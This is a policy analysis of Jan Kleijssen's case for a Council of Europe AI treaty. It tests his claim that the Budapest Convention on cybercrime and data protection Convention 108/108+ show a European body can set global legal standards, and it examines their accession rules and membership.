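# Jan Kleijssen on the Budapest Convention and Convention 108 as models for an AI treaty

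## Jan Kleijssen and his argument for a global AI treaty

Jan Kleijssen is a Dutch lawyer who directed the Council of Europe's work on the information society and on crime from 2011 to 2023. In those years the organisation began to prepare the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Kleijssen argued that a European body could write AI rules for countries well outside Europe. In his view it had already done something similar twice, with the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime and with Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty.

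### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union (EU), which can pass laws that apply directly in its 27 member states. European governments founded the Council of Europe in 1949, after the Second World War, to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Swiss Cyber Storm's *AI and Human Rights* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk by Kleijssen, the organisation deals with every matter of government except national defence and has produced some 200 treaties. Kleijssen's earlier statements mention 47 members because they predate Russia's expulsion in 2022.

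The Council of Europe's main legal tool is the treaty, which it calls a convention. It cannot legislate for its members, and a convention binds only the states that consent to it. Work on a convention usually starts with the Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body made up of the members' foreign ministers or their deputies. The Committee gives a group of government experts a mandate to draft the text, later adopts it, and opens it for signature. By signing, a state announces its intention to join. It takes on the treaty's duties only when it later ratifies the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. A state bound by a treaty in force is called a "party" to it.

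Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many states a treaty binds. In 2015 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol (a treaty that supplements or amends an earlier one) on foreign terrorist fighters. The entry in the Dutch Treaty Database, *Additional Protocol to the Council of Europe Convention*, shows that Belgium signed on the first day, 22 October 2015, and ratified in May 2023. Bulgaria signed in November 2015, and the entry lists no ratification. Albania ratified in June 2016 but was not bound by the protocol until July 2017, because a treaty of this kind enters into force only once a minimum number of states have ratified it.

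Some Council of Europe treaties are open to states outside the organisation. These states usually join by accession, a single step that requires no prior signature, typically after the Committee of Ministers invites them. Some treaties also let non-members that took part in the negotiations sign and ratify as members do. Five non-members (the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See) are observer states, with a standing right to attend the organisation's work.

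### Kleijssen's role

Kleijssen joined the Council of Europe in 1983 as a lawyer at its European Commission of Human Rights. In 2011 he became Director of Information Society and Action against Crime. According to Swiss Cyber Storm's *Jan Kleijssen* (2025), he led about 200 staff working on subjects including cybercrime, data protection and AI until he retired in February 2023. He then became an independent consultant and an adviser to ALLAI, an organisation that campaigns for responsible AI.

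His directorate also supplied the secretariat of CAHAI, the committee that studied from 2019 to 2021 whether an AI treaty was feasible. Governments made the decisions, while his staff organised the meetings and prepared papers. But in his Leiden University lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Kleijssen (2023) recalled that "I pushed hard" for the organisation to take up AI. His account of the two older treaties therefore comes from the official who had been responsible for both and wanted a third.

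Kleijssen never published the argument as a list of premises. The numbered version below combines several statements, some of which are stronger evidence of his views than others. The fullest early version is Justice Trends' interview *Justice and beyond*, which consists of questions and his answers. Leiden University's biographical profile, *Jan Kleijssen*, dates the interview to June 2021. Tech For Good's *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*, an interview from March 2022, mixes quotations with the journalist's own summary. The conference abstract of 2025 is unsigned, so its wording may not be his.

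### Premise 1: AI now takes decisions that affect people's rights

In June 2021 Kleijssen told Justice Trends that governments were delegating to AI systems decisions that people had traditionally made. He left aside trivial uses such as suggesting songs, which have little effect on people's rights, unlike decisions on court cases or applications for government jobs.

His main example is the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to look for fraud among families who received benefits, and demanded large repayments from the families it flagged. As Tech For Good reported, a parliamentary inquiry found that people with non-Dutch family names had faced discrimination and that spelling mistakes on forms had been treated as attempted fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. In the March 2022 interview, Kleijssen complained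 that nobody had tested the system, overseen it or recognised its biases. He described a single mother on €1,000 a month who had to repay €100,000 within six months.

His figures for the scale of the harm are less reliable. In 2022 he spoke of more than 1,000 children the authorities had taken from their parents, and in the 2023 lecture of some 3,000. In the lecture he also said that up to 35,000 people had faced accusations of fraud, 94 percent of them wrongly, while the journalist in 2022 wrote of over 20,000 families. Neither text gives a source for these numbers, but the premise does not depend on them. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, examined the affair at the Dutch parliament's request. According to Kleijssen, it observed in October 2021 that algorithms had made discriminatory practices systematic and that other countries might have the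 same problem.

### Premise 2: Ethical charters are not enough, so binding law is necessary

By 2021 companies, governments and civil society groups had issued many ethical charters for AI. Kleijssen thought them useful as a source of ideas for legislation. But in March 2022 he objected that they give an injured person no remedy, because "we cannot go to court and invoke an ethical standard". Even if the Dutch tax authorities had adopted one, he said, no court could have enforced it.

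The Dutch case fits this premise less well than the first one. Kleijssen had told Justice Trends that the European Convention on Human Rights already applies to machines and partly covers many of the concerns. The Netherlands was a party to that convention throughout the scandal, so the families had binding law to rely on. According to the Tech For Good journalist, the courts turned them away because they assumed an automatic system could not make mistakes. That looks more like a failure to apply existing law than an absence of law. The example supports the narrower claim that general human rights law needs specific duties added for AI, such as testing and human oversight.

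A treaty places duties on states, and whether an individual can rely on it in court depends on national law. Global Government Forum's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) said member countries would approve the treaty and then each write the rules into its own legislation. National statutes or an EU law could provide the same remedy without a treaty. Premise 2 therefore supports binding rules in general, and a separate argument is needed for why they should come from the Council of Europe.

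Some governments resisted binding rules of any kind. In July 2020 Kleijssen described the mood as "overwhelming agreement — but not yet consensus". In the March 2022 interview he explained that justice ministries leaned towards common rules, while a number of economics ministries, often in the same government, feared that these "would hamper innovation in the race with the US and China".

In 2021 CAHAI consulted public bodies, companies, civil society groups and academic institutions. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) covers 260 institutional responses received between 30 March and 9 May. The questionnaire asked, among other things, whether self-regulation by companies was sufficient to protect human rights and whether it was more efficient than government regulation. In *AI policy, message delivered*, ECNL, a civil society group, read the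 results as clear support for a binding instrument. Civil society was the largest category of respondent at 31 percent, compared with 19 percent for private business. Kleijssen's secretariat prepared the analysis with help from an outside academic. Because 234 of the 260 respondents represented European bodies, the consultation could not show much about demand for a treaty outside Europe.

In reply to the economics ministries, Tech For Good argues that medicine and finance have flourished in Europe under very tight rules, and that the medical sector developed one of the main COVID-19 vaccines in record time. The article doesn't quote Kleijssen here, though the context suggests that the argument reflects his view. It is a fair answer to anyone who thinks strict regulation and innovation cannot coexist, but it doesn't show that the rules left growth unaffected, because nobody knows how those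 sectors would have grown under lighter ones.

It also does little to address the worry about competitors. A drug maker faces demanding regulators in the United States as well as in Europe, whereas an AI developer in a country outside the treaty might face no comparable duties. That worry weakens as more countries accept the same rules, which gives Kleijssen a reason to want a treaty that includes countries outside Europe.

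### Premise 3: A regional organisation has set global benchmarks before

In June 2021, Kleijssen asked why a European organisation should pursue a global AI treaty, and answered that "we have set global benchmarks in the field of technology before". He cited the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which by his count had 65 ratifications, many from outside Europe, and said the Council of Europe had carried out related activities in more than 130 countries during the previous year. He also cited Convention 108 on data protection, which he called a precursor of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

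He repeated the comparison in the Leiden lecture of June 2023, this time applying it directly to the AI treaty. He said the new convention would involve many more parties than the EU's own AI law and aimed at a global impact, "Much like Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention". He added that the organisation's treaties had at first been for member states only, but the Council of Europe came to see that they could serve as global benchmarks. The abstract of his 2025 talk uses the same two precedents and goes a little further, with the claim that the Council of Europe "is setting binding legal standards on a global level". The phrase describes current work on AI, but the abstract is unsigned.

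A 2018 amending protocol created a modernised version of Convention 108, known as Convention 108+. There is little evidence of Kleijssen's view of it. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2019), the minutes of a data protection committee, records him telling members that a conference of privacy commissioners in Tirana the month before had shown "outstanding support for Convention 108+ as global standard". He was briefing the committee as a director and reporting other people's support. He doesn't mention Convention 108+ in his answers to Justice Trends or in the Leiden lecture.

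### Premise 4: The Council of Europe can act fast

A slow organisation would be a poor choice for regulating a fast-moving technology, and in the June 2021 interview Kleijssen gave two examples of the Council of Europe acting quickly. One followed the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996, when the organisation quickly negotiated a protocol banning human cloning. Kleijssen held up the same episode as a model for AI in *How to regulate the development of artificial intelligence?*, an undated statement on the organisation's website, but there he credited the ban to the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine. The ban is actually in a 1998 protocol to that convention, so the interview is correct.

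The other example is the protocol on foreign terrorist fighters, people who travel abroad to commit terrorist acts or to train for them. Kleijssen called it "the fastest treaty ever", and said that the Council of Europe had negotiated it in seven weeks after the attacks on *Charlie Hebdo* and the Bataclan. An article in the criminal law journal *eucrim*, *The Additional Protocol to the Council of Europe Convention*, gives the dates:

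| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Committee of Ministers sets up a drafting committee | 22 January 2015 |
| Committee drafts the text | 23 February to 26 March 2015 |
| Standing counter-terrorism committee finalises it | 8 to 10 April 2015 |
| Committee of Ministers adopts it | 19 May 2015 |
| Protocol opens for signature in Riga | 22 October 2015 |

The negotiation took 46 days from the first drafting session to the final text, so "seven weeks" is accurate. It took nearly four months to get from mandate to adoption, and another two years for the protocol to enter into force. Kleijssen is partly wrong about what prompted the protocol. The attack on *Charlie Hebdo* came in January 2015, but the Bataclan attack came in November, after the protocol had opened for signature.

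United Nations Security Council Resolution 2178, adopted in September 2014, had also settled a good deal for the negotiators by requiring states to criminalise travel for terrorist purposes and the funding of such travel. The protocol, which has 14 articles and supplements a 2005 convention, follows the resolution's wording closely in places. One planned offence, "being recruited" for terrorism, was harder to draft than expected because the drafters could not agree how active a person had to be to commit it. They replaced it with participation in a terrorist group. The pace also left little time for scrutiny. Agence Europe's *PACE reservations on draft additional protocol to terrorism prevention convention* (2015) reported that the Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, received a request for its opinion on 20 April 2015, used its urgency procedure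 and had reservations about the draft.

Both examples are short additions to existing treaties, each on a narrow subject. An AI treaty had no parent treaty to supplement and covered a much wider subject. Kleijssen allowed for this in the same interview, saying that negotiating a full treaty "may take a little longer". Premise 4 shows that the organisation can move quickly once governments largely agree on what they want, but they had not yet done so on AI.

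### The conclusion, and three senses of "global"

From these premises Kleijssen concluded in June 2021 that the Council of Europe was "very well placed" to prepare a treaty on AI. He expressed the ambition to reach beyond Europe most clearly in the 2023 lecture. His case for the Council depends mostly on premise 3, since the Dutch scandal and the weakness of ethical charters would support binding rules from almost any legislator.

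Premise 3 depends in turn on the word "global", which can mean at least three things when applied to a treaty. The distinction is this report's, not Kleijssen's, and is meant to test his premise.

1. **Open in law to any state.** The treaty's text allows countries anywhere to join, even if on conditions such as an invitation. Berge, in *Remarks by Bjørn Berge, Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe*, relied on this sense when he described Conventions 108 and 108+ as "open to parties throughout the world". The AI treaty is likewise open to non-European countries. This is the easiest test to pass, because a treaty could be open to every state on earth and have no party outside Europe.

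2. **Joined in fact by states on several continents.** Here the evidence is the list of ratifications and accessions. Kleijssen had this sense in mind when he counted the Budapest Convention's parties outside Europe. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, applies a similar test to the AI treaty, whose future value he ties to ratifications beyond Europe and to what states do with its principles at home.

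3. **Copied in the laws of states that have not joined.** A government may borrow a treaty's definitions or offences for its own statutes and never become a party. This is the hardest kind of influence to establish, since two similar laws may have a common ancestor or may simply answer the same problem. Kleijssen's remark about the GDPR sounds like a case of it but isn't one, because every EU member state is a party to Convention 108. His figure of more than 130 countries comes closer. It was twice the number of parties he gave for the Budapest Convention, so the Council of Europe was at work in many countries that had not joined. Whether those countries then changed their laws is a separate matter, and the figure cannot settle it.

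## The Budapest Convention as a precedent

The Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in November 2001, is a criminal law treaty. Each party must outlaw certain acts, give its police and prosecutors certain powers over electronic data, and help other parties with their investigations.

### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) requires every party to criminalise certain acts, including breaking into a computer system, intercepting private transmissions, damaging data and selling tools designed for such attacks. It also covers computer-related forgery and fraud, child sexual abuse material, and copyright infringement on a commercial scale. Parties have some discretion. For example, a state may punish illegal access only when the intruder got past security measures.

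The second group of duties concerns evidence. Authorities must be able to order a company to preserve data before it disappears, to hand data over, and to record in real time where a communication came from and where it went. They must also be able to intercept its content, though national law confines this power to serious offences. The other powers generally extend to any crime with electronic evidence, so they could apply to a murder case where a text message is key evidence.

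Article 15 requires safeguards for human rights, including proportionality and, where appropriate, independent supervision. The details depend on each state's national law and the human rights treaties it has joined. Parties outside Europe aren't bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so protection can vary a good deal among parties.

Suppose that a prosecutor in Ghana is investigating an online fraud, and the suspect's messages are on a company's server in Japan. Both countries are parties to the convention. The company might delete the messages within days, so under the cooperation rules the prosecutor first asks Japan to preserve them, through the contact point that each party must staff around the clock. The prosecutor has to identify the offence and the data, and promise that a formal request will follow. Japan must then preserve the data for at least 60 days. At this stage,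 it generally cannot object that the conduct is not a crime under Japanese law.

Preservation only stops the data from disappearing. To obtain the messages, Ghana sends Japan a request for mutual assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another. Japanese authorities use their own legal powers to get the messages from the company, then pass them on to Ghana. Japan may refuse if it considers the offence political, or thinks that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. It may also be entitled to refuse if the conduct is not a crime in Japan. The common list of offences makes that last ground for refusal less likely to arise, and the common powers give Japan a legal way to secure the data.

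Under Article 32, the prosecutor can get the data without going through the Japanese authorities if it is public, or if someone with legal authority to disclose it agrees.

### How a non-member joins

Four non-members (Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States) helped to draft the treaty and could sign it directly, as Council of Europe members could. South Africa signed but has never ratified. Any other non-member has to accede. Article 37 of the Council of Europe treaty gives the legal rule, and the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a leaflet dated July 2026, describes the practice:

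1. The state produces a law, or at least a draft, which indicates that it already applies the treaty's provisions or is likely to.
2. Its foreign minister, or another authorised representative, writes to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe to express interest in joining.
3. The existing parties consider the request, and all of them must agree.
4. The Committee of Ministers invites the state to accede.
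5. The state completes its own procedures for joining a treaty and deposits a document of accession. The treaty binds it from the first day of the month after another three months have passed.

Papua New Guinea, for example, deposited its accession on 6 May 2026 and was bound from 1 September. Under this process, a state also changes its law, or prepares to, before it is assured of an invitation, which any single existing party can block.

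### How global is it?

The treaty meets the first of the three tests because it is legally open to any state, subject to that veto. This openness was deliberate. According to the preamble, European justice ministers meeting in London in 2000 wanted "the largest possible number of States" to become parties.

The second test is actual membership. Kleijssen gave 65 ratifications in June 2021, and the July 2026 leaflet lists 82 parties, of which 37 are outside Europe:

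| Region | Parties | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13 | Benin, Cabo Verde, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Tunisia |
| Americas | 13 | Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Grenada, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, United States |
| Oceania | 7 | Australia, Fiji, Kiribati, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Tonga, Vanuatu |
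| Asia | 4 | Israel, Japan, Philippines, Sri Lanka |

A newer list, the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*, adds Kazakhstan and Seychelles, bringing the total to 84 parties, 39 of them outside Europe. The other 45 are all the members of the Council of Europe except Ireland, which has signed but not ratified the convention.

The abstract of Kleijssen's 2025 talk put the Convention's membership at seventy, which was already out of date and understates his case. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) dates each recent accession, and counting back from its total shows that membership passed 70 in April 2024. The European Commission's *Toelichting bij COM(2025)417* (2025), a proposal for the EU to join a newer UN treaty, gave the membership as 80 in 2025.

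The third test is whether states that have not joined copy the treaty. The Council of Europe reports that by June 2021, 158 states, about 80 percent of the world's total, had used it as a guideline or source for their own legislation. Its *Benefits of acceding* gives a figure of 164 states, or 85 percent, by December 2025. At that point 81 states were parties, so at least 83 others had drawn on the treaty without being bound by it.

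The figure comes from the organisation that promotes the treaty, and "guideline or source" could mean anything from a copied statute to one borrowed definition. Some of the 83 were also preparing to join. EU Cyber Direct, a cyber diplomacy project, describes a more specific case, in which Australia worked with seven Pacific island countries to bring their cybercrime laws into line with the treaty. Tonga, Fiji and Vanuatu were already parties or have since joined, while Samoa, Solomon Islands, Niue and Tuvalu have not.

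### Can an old treaty keep up?

A good model for an AI treaty must be able to adapt to new conditions. Lawyers call such a treaty a "living instrument", and the Budapest Convention, which dates from 2001, has some claim to the label. Its definitions are general enough to cover technology that did not exist when governments wrote them, and the parties' Cybercrime Convention Committee issues guidance notes on how to apply the text to new developments.

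Larger changes are harder because an amendment enters into force only when every party has accepted it. The parties have therefore put new material into protocols, which bind only the states that ratify them. The first protocol, from 2003, deals with racist and xenophobic material and had 38 parties in June 2026.

The Second Additional Protocol, opened for signature in May 2022, is meant to fix weaknesses in the procedure that the Ghanaian prosecutor had to use. Requests between governments take time, and an investigator may not know which country holds the data. The protocol lets authorities in one party order a service provider in another to hand over subscriber information, such as the name, address and billing records behind an account, without going through that provider's government. They can also ask registrars directly who registered a domain name. The protocol also provides for faster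 cooperation in emergencies and for joint investigations, and it includes safeguards for personal data.

By June 2026, 52 states had signed the protocol and four had ratified it: Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. (The July leaflet lists three, omitting Costa Rica.) It needs five ratifications to enter into force, so on the June count it was one short after four years. Ghana has signed but not ratified, and its prosecutor would still have to go through the Japanese authorities. The parties can agree on an update, but they have been slow to put it into effect.

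### The states that stayed out

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but became the only Council of Europe member never to sign it, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026). Alexander Seger, former executive secretary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee, has said this was because Russian officials misread one of the articles as infringing their country's sovereignty. It seems most likely that this was Article 32, which lets investigators bypass another party's authorities in limited cases.

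Russia drafted its own convention and proposed it as the basis for a UN treaty. China, which had not joined the Budapest Convention either, backed the effort. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a text.

Criminals can operate from countries that have not joined the Budapest Convention. The European Commission, which has long supported the convention, makes this point when it argues for the UN treaty. It says that cybercriminals hide in convenient jurisdictions, and that the new treaty would allow cooperation with many countries that have no agreement with the EU or its members. Still, I think it is partly right to reply that a treaty on sharing evidence needs trust, and that adding governments which would not answer requests in good faith achieves little.

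Meyer, in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, wrote in December 2024 that uptake of the Budapest Convention in Asia and Africa was "spotty", and named Egypt, India and Indonesia among the absentees. This has become less true of Africa, where eight of the present 14 parties have joined since December 2023. It remains true of Asia, where the convention has only five parties outside the Council of Europe, even counting Kazakhstan. China, India and Indonesia are not parties, while South Korea, Malaysia and Timor-Leste have invitations to join.

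Meyer's explanation is that states want to help negotiate the treaties they are to join, and most of the non-European parties had no part in writing this one. The Council of Europe replies that a new party joins the Cybercrime Convention Committee and can help negotiate future instruments, whatever its role in the original. This gives a new party real influence over protocols and guidance but little power over the 2001 text, which it has to accept with only a short list of permitted reservations.

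### Is it the only cybercrime treaty?

In June 2021 Kleijssen told Justice Trends that there was "only one treaty in the world on cybercrime". This was already wrong, because the Arab League had adopted a convention on information technology offences in 2010 and the African Union one on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014. He was more careful a year later in a speech to an internet governance conference, transcribed in EuroDIG's *Keynote 02 2022* (2022), where he called the Budapest Convention the only instrument "on a global level". That was fair, since the other two are regional.

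The abstract of his 2025 talk, published by Swiss Cyber Storm, returns to the broader claim and calls the Budapest Convention "the only international treaty on cybercrime to date". The UN General Assembly had already adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024.

The UN treaty opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on 4 December 2026 that 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. The United States has not signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three ratifying countries as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and shows that China and Russia signed on the first day. India and Indonesia signed in September 2026, according to the database's log of changes. The Budapest Convention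 is therefore still the only cybercrime treaty in force with parties on every inhabited continent, which is a narrower version of Kleijssen's claim.

The UN treaty is also some of the best evidence of the Budapest Convention's influence. According to the European Commission, the UN treaty's list of offences draws on the older convention and adds online fraud, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. China and Russia have therefore signed a text modelled in part on one they refused to join. Unlike the Budapest Convention, the UN treaty limits the exchange of electronic evidence to serious crimes, which the Commission links to the lower trust among so many states.

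Governments are already discussing a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian proposal that covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, and a Chinese one that would criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and Norway have urged restraint. As Meyer argues, a universal forum gives a treaty more legitimacy. But it also brings in governments with very different ideas of what should be a crime, which is one reason to start with a smaller group.

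### Why states join

Any country can copy the Budapest Convention without becoming a party. The main reason to join is that a country's prosecutors can then ask more than 80 other states for evidence of any crime that leaves an electronic trace, and each accession adds another state to that number. The Council of Europe also suggests that private companies are more willing to cooperate with a party's authorities, because a party must have proper laws and safeguards in place.

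Training is another attraction, particularly for poorer countries. The Council of Europe runs a cybercrime office in Romania that helps governments draft laws and build investigative capacity. States that have joined, or have asked to, may get priority. Officials from the parties also meet in the Cybercrime Convention Committee, where they exchange experience and make contacts they can use in later cases.

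Joining the Budapest Convention brings burdens, despite the July leaflet's promotional claim that more than 20 years of experience have revealed "no disadvantages." A party has to pass the necessary laws, staff a contact point day and night, and devote police time to other countries' cases. The other members benefit when a new party takes on these burdens. A state that only copies the text may improve its criminal code, but the treaty doesn't oblige foreign authorities to answer its prosecutors.

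## Convention 108 and Convention 108+ as precedents

Convention 108 limits what governments and companies may do with information about people. The Council of Europe opened it for signature on 28 January 1981, and it entered into force in October 1985.

### What Convention 108 requires

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing of Personal Data* (1981) obliges each party to write basic principles into its own law. The treaty covers computer processing of "personal data", meaning any information about an identified or identifiable individual. Whoever holds the data must obtain it fairly and lawfully, store it for a specified purpose, and not use it in ways that conflict with that purpose. The data must be accurate and no more extensive than the purpose requires. Data about race, political opinions, religion, health, sexual life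 or criminal convictions needs additional safeguards.

The treaty also gives people rights over their own data. Suppose a bank in Uruguay keeps a computer file on a customer who lives in Senegal. Both countries are parties. The customer can find out whether the file exists, get its contents in an intelligible form, and have the data corrected or erased if the bank has broken the rules. If the bank ignores the request, Uruguayan law must provide a remedy. The customer can also send the request through Senegal's designated authority.

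The treaty also covers data transfers between countries. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), governments worried that companies would move their processing to "data havens", countries with weak data laws or none, and some governments had begun to require export licences. But such controls could obstruct the free flow of information. Under Article 12, a party generally may not block a transfer to another party on privacy grounds alone, because both apply the same principles.

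Convention 108 lets governments exclude whole categories of files. They can also set aside most of its principles for reasons such as state security or fighting crime, if their law allows it and the measure is necessary in a democratic society. The 1981 text does not require an independent regulator. A 2001 protocol added that duty, but only for the states that joined it.

### The "grandmother" of the GDPR

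The Swiss Cyber Storm abstract of Kleijssen's 2025 talk calls Convention 108 "the grandmother of today's GDPR". While governments were drafting the convention, the European Commission decided to wait for the result before acting on data protection itself. De Terwangne (2022) explains in *Privacy and data protection in Europe* that the convention left states so much room that their laws diverged, which obstructed the flow of data within the EU. The EU responded with a more precise directive in 1995, and in 2016 it adopted the still more uniform GDPR to replace it.

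The GDPR defines personal data in almost the same words as the 1981 treaty, Convention 108. It also keeps the treaty's rules on purpose and accuracy, the special protection for sensitive data, and the right to see and correct one's own file. EU law in turn influenced the modernised treaty, Convention 108+, which takes its concept of "data processing" from the 1995 directive. Its negotiators kept it compatible with the GDPR so that EU members would not face conflicting duties.

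"Grandmother" is therefore a fair description. However, the abstract's claim that virtually no country had data protection legislation at the time is overstated. According to the explanatory report, seven member states already had general laws (Austria, Denmark, France, West Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden), and several others were well on the way to adopting them. The drafters built on these laws and on two Council of Europe resolutions from 1973 and 1974, turning principles that were already spreading through Western Europe into binding international law.

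### Who has joined

The drafters left the word "European" out of Convention 108's title because they wanted states outside Europe to join. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States sent observers to the negotiations. Article 23 lets the Committee of Ministers invite any state that is not a member of the Council of Europe to accede. An invitation needs the majority set by the Council's statute and the agreement of every party with a seat on the Committee. Non-European parties have no seat, so they cannot veto an invitation, but the Council consults them.

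The clause went unused for more than two decades. According to Colin Bennett's *The Globalization of Convention 108* (2020), active promotion of the treaty to non-European states began in 2008. In July of that year, the ministers' deputies agreed that the treaty's committee, made up of representatives of the parties, should give its view on every request to join.

In 2013, 32 years after the treaty opened for signature, Uruguay became its first non-European party. It acceded in April, and the treaty took effect there on 1 August. Senegal, Mauritius, Tunisia, Cabo Verde, Mexico and Argentina followed, and Morocco acceded last, in May 2019. By September 2017, Burkina Faso had an invitation to accede, but it did not do so. Such invitations lapse after five years.

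In early 2025, Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, counted 46 member states and nine non-members as parties. Eight of the nine are the countries above. The other appears to be Russia, which joined while it was a member of the Council of Europe and is still on the Dutch Treaty Database's list of parties in *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing*. So only eight parties joined as non-members under Article 23. The total of 55 is the same as in November 2020, when de Terwangne counted 47 members and eight others.

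Other countries attend the committee's meetings without joining. According to Kleijssen's abstract, about twenty more states regularly take part. The Council of Europe's *National information* page lists Canada, Japan, the Holy See and the United States as observers. The Council of Europe's report on the June 2026 meeting names Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Kazakhstan and the Philippines as the observer states present.

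Observers can follow the committee's work, report on developments at home and get advice. The committee offered Kazakhstan its support, for example, after a vice minister described the country's plans. Observers can also have some influence on the rules, as Canada and the United States did by taking part in consultations on the modernised treaty. But observers take on none of the treaty's duties, so their attendance suggests interest more than commitment.

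### What Convention 108+ adds

By 2010, there was wide agreement that a treaty written for the computers of the 1970s needed updating. The Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) keeps the original principles and adds several new duties and rights:

| Subject | Convention 108 | Convention 108+ |
|---|---|---|
| Paper records | Optional | Covered if the records are structured and searchable |
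| Sensitive data | Includes race, beliefs, health and convictions | Adds genetic data, biometric identification and trade-union membership |
| Data breaches | No duty to report | Organisations must report serious breaches to the regulator |
| Automated decisions | No specific right | People can have their views considered and learn the reasoning |
| New uses of data | No prior assessment | Organisations must first examine the likely effect on people's rights |
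| Regulator | Not required by the 1981 text | Independent, with powers to investigate and impose penalties |

The right to have one's views considered applies when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone. A law can authorise exceptions if it includes other safeguards.

Convention 108+ also changes how a country joins. Before any accession, the convention's committee must assess the candidate's level of data protection and, where necessary, recommend changes. The Committee of Ministers then decides in light of that opinion, and every existing party must agree, including those outside Europe. The convention's committee already gives opinions under the 2008 arrangement, but the new text makes them a treaty requirement. It also provides for reviews after a country has joined, which the original treaty does not.

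This scrutiny should make membership a more reliable sign that a country protects personal data, but it may also slow accession. An expert evaluation of Costa Rica's law dates from 2020, and the committee was still discussing the country's case in June 2026.

### Still waiting for ratifications

The amending protocol that creates Convention 108+ opened for signature on 10 October 2018. For the first five years, it could enter into force only if every party to Convention 108 ratified it. It can now also enter into force with 38 ratifications, but the new rules would then bind only the states that have ratified it.

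The Committee of Ministers had urged governments to bring the protocol into force within three years. According to the committee's June 2026 report, the protocol had 46 signatures and 34 ratifications. It needed four more ratifications to enter into force. Moldova had been the most recent country to ratify it, in May.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* log lists nine ratifications between April and November 2023, but only three (Greece, Monaco and Moldova) in the following two and a half years. At the later pace, the protocol would reach 38 ratifications in about 2029.

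The delay comes mainly from the Council of Europe's members. There are 34 ratifications in total, so at least 12 of the 46 members have yet to ratify. Three non-members, Uruguay, Mauritius and Argentina, have already ratified.

The delay also affects states that want to join. According to a 2022 Council of Europe note on accession, which has the same title as the treaty (*Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing*), a state can no longer join Convention 108 without also accepting the 2018 protocol. New parties must therefore accept standards that many existing parties have not, which may be one reason membership has stopped growing.

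### The incentive to join

The main practical attraction of joining Convention 108 is that it can help a country receive personal data from the EU. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU, but data can move freely to a country if the European Commission decides that its protection is "adequate". This is valuable to any country whose companies handle European customers' data. Under a recital in the GDPR, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, the Commission should take into account a country's international commitments, in particular accession to Convention 108.

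Accession to Convention 108 helps a country's case for an EU adequacy decision, but it is neither required nor a guarantee. Brazil and the EU announced a mutual adequacy decision in January 2026, when Brazil was only an observer on the convention's committee.

Bennett's *The Modernized Convention 108* presents free data flows among the parties as a compelling reason for outside countries to join, since they avoid the EU's lengthy assessment. But Article 14 of the modernised treaty lets a party bound by a regional organisation's shared rules restrict transfers to other parties. EU members can therefore keep applying the GDPR's transfer rules to Senegal or Mexico. For data from the EU, which is probably the data these countries most want, the Commission's decision still matters more than the treaty.

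### The case for a world standard

Scholars including Bennett, a political scientist in Canada, and Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, think Convention 108+ could still become a world standard. Bennett starts from four strengths that the scholars Paul de Hert and Vagelis Papakonstantinou identified in the original treaty: it is binding, its text is short and flexible, it covers the police as well as companies, and it rests on established human rights law.

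Bennett reports Greenleaf's finding that Convention 108+ contains most of the GDPR's important provisions in less prescriptive form. The main differences are that it lacks a right to move one's data to another service and a specific "right to be forgotten", and that its requirements on enforcement and fines are weaker. Greenleaf also expects the review of countries seeking to join to be stricter than under the old treaty, though with some flexibility. A country that passes that review and enforces its law properly may satisfy the EU as well. Bennett concludes that many governments could find the treaty easier to adopt than the GDPR.

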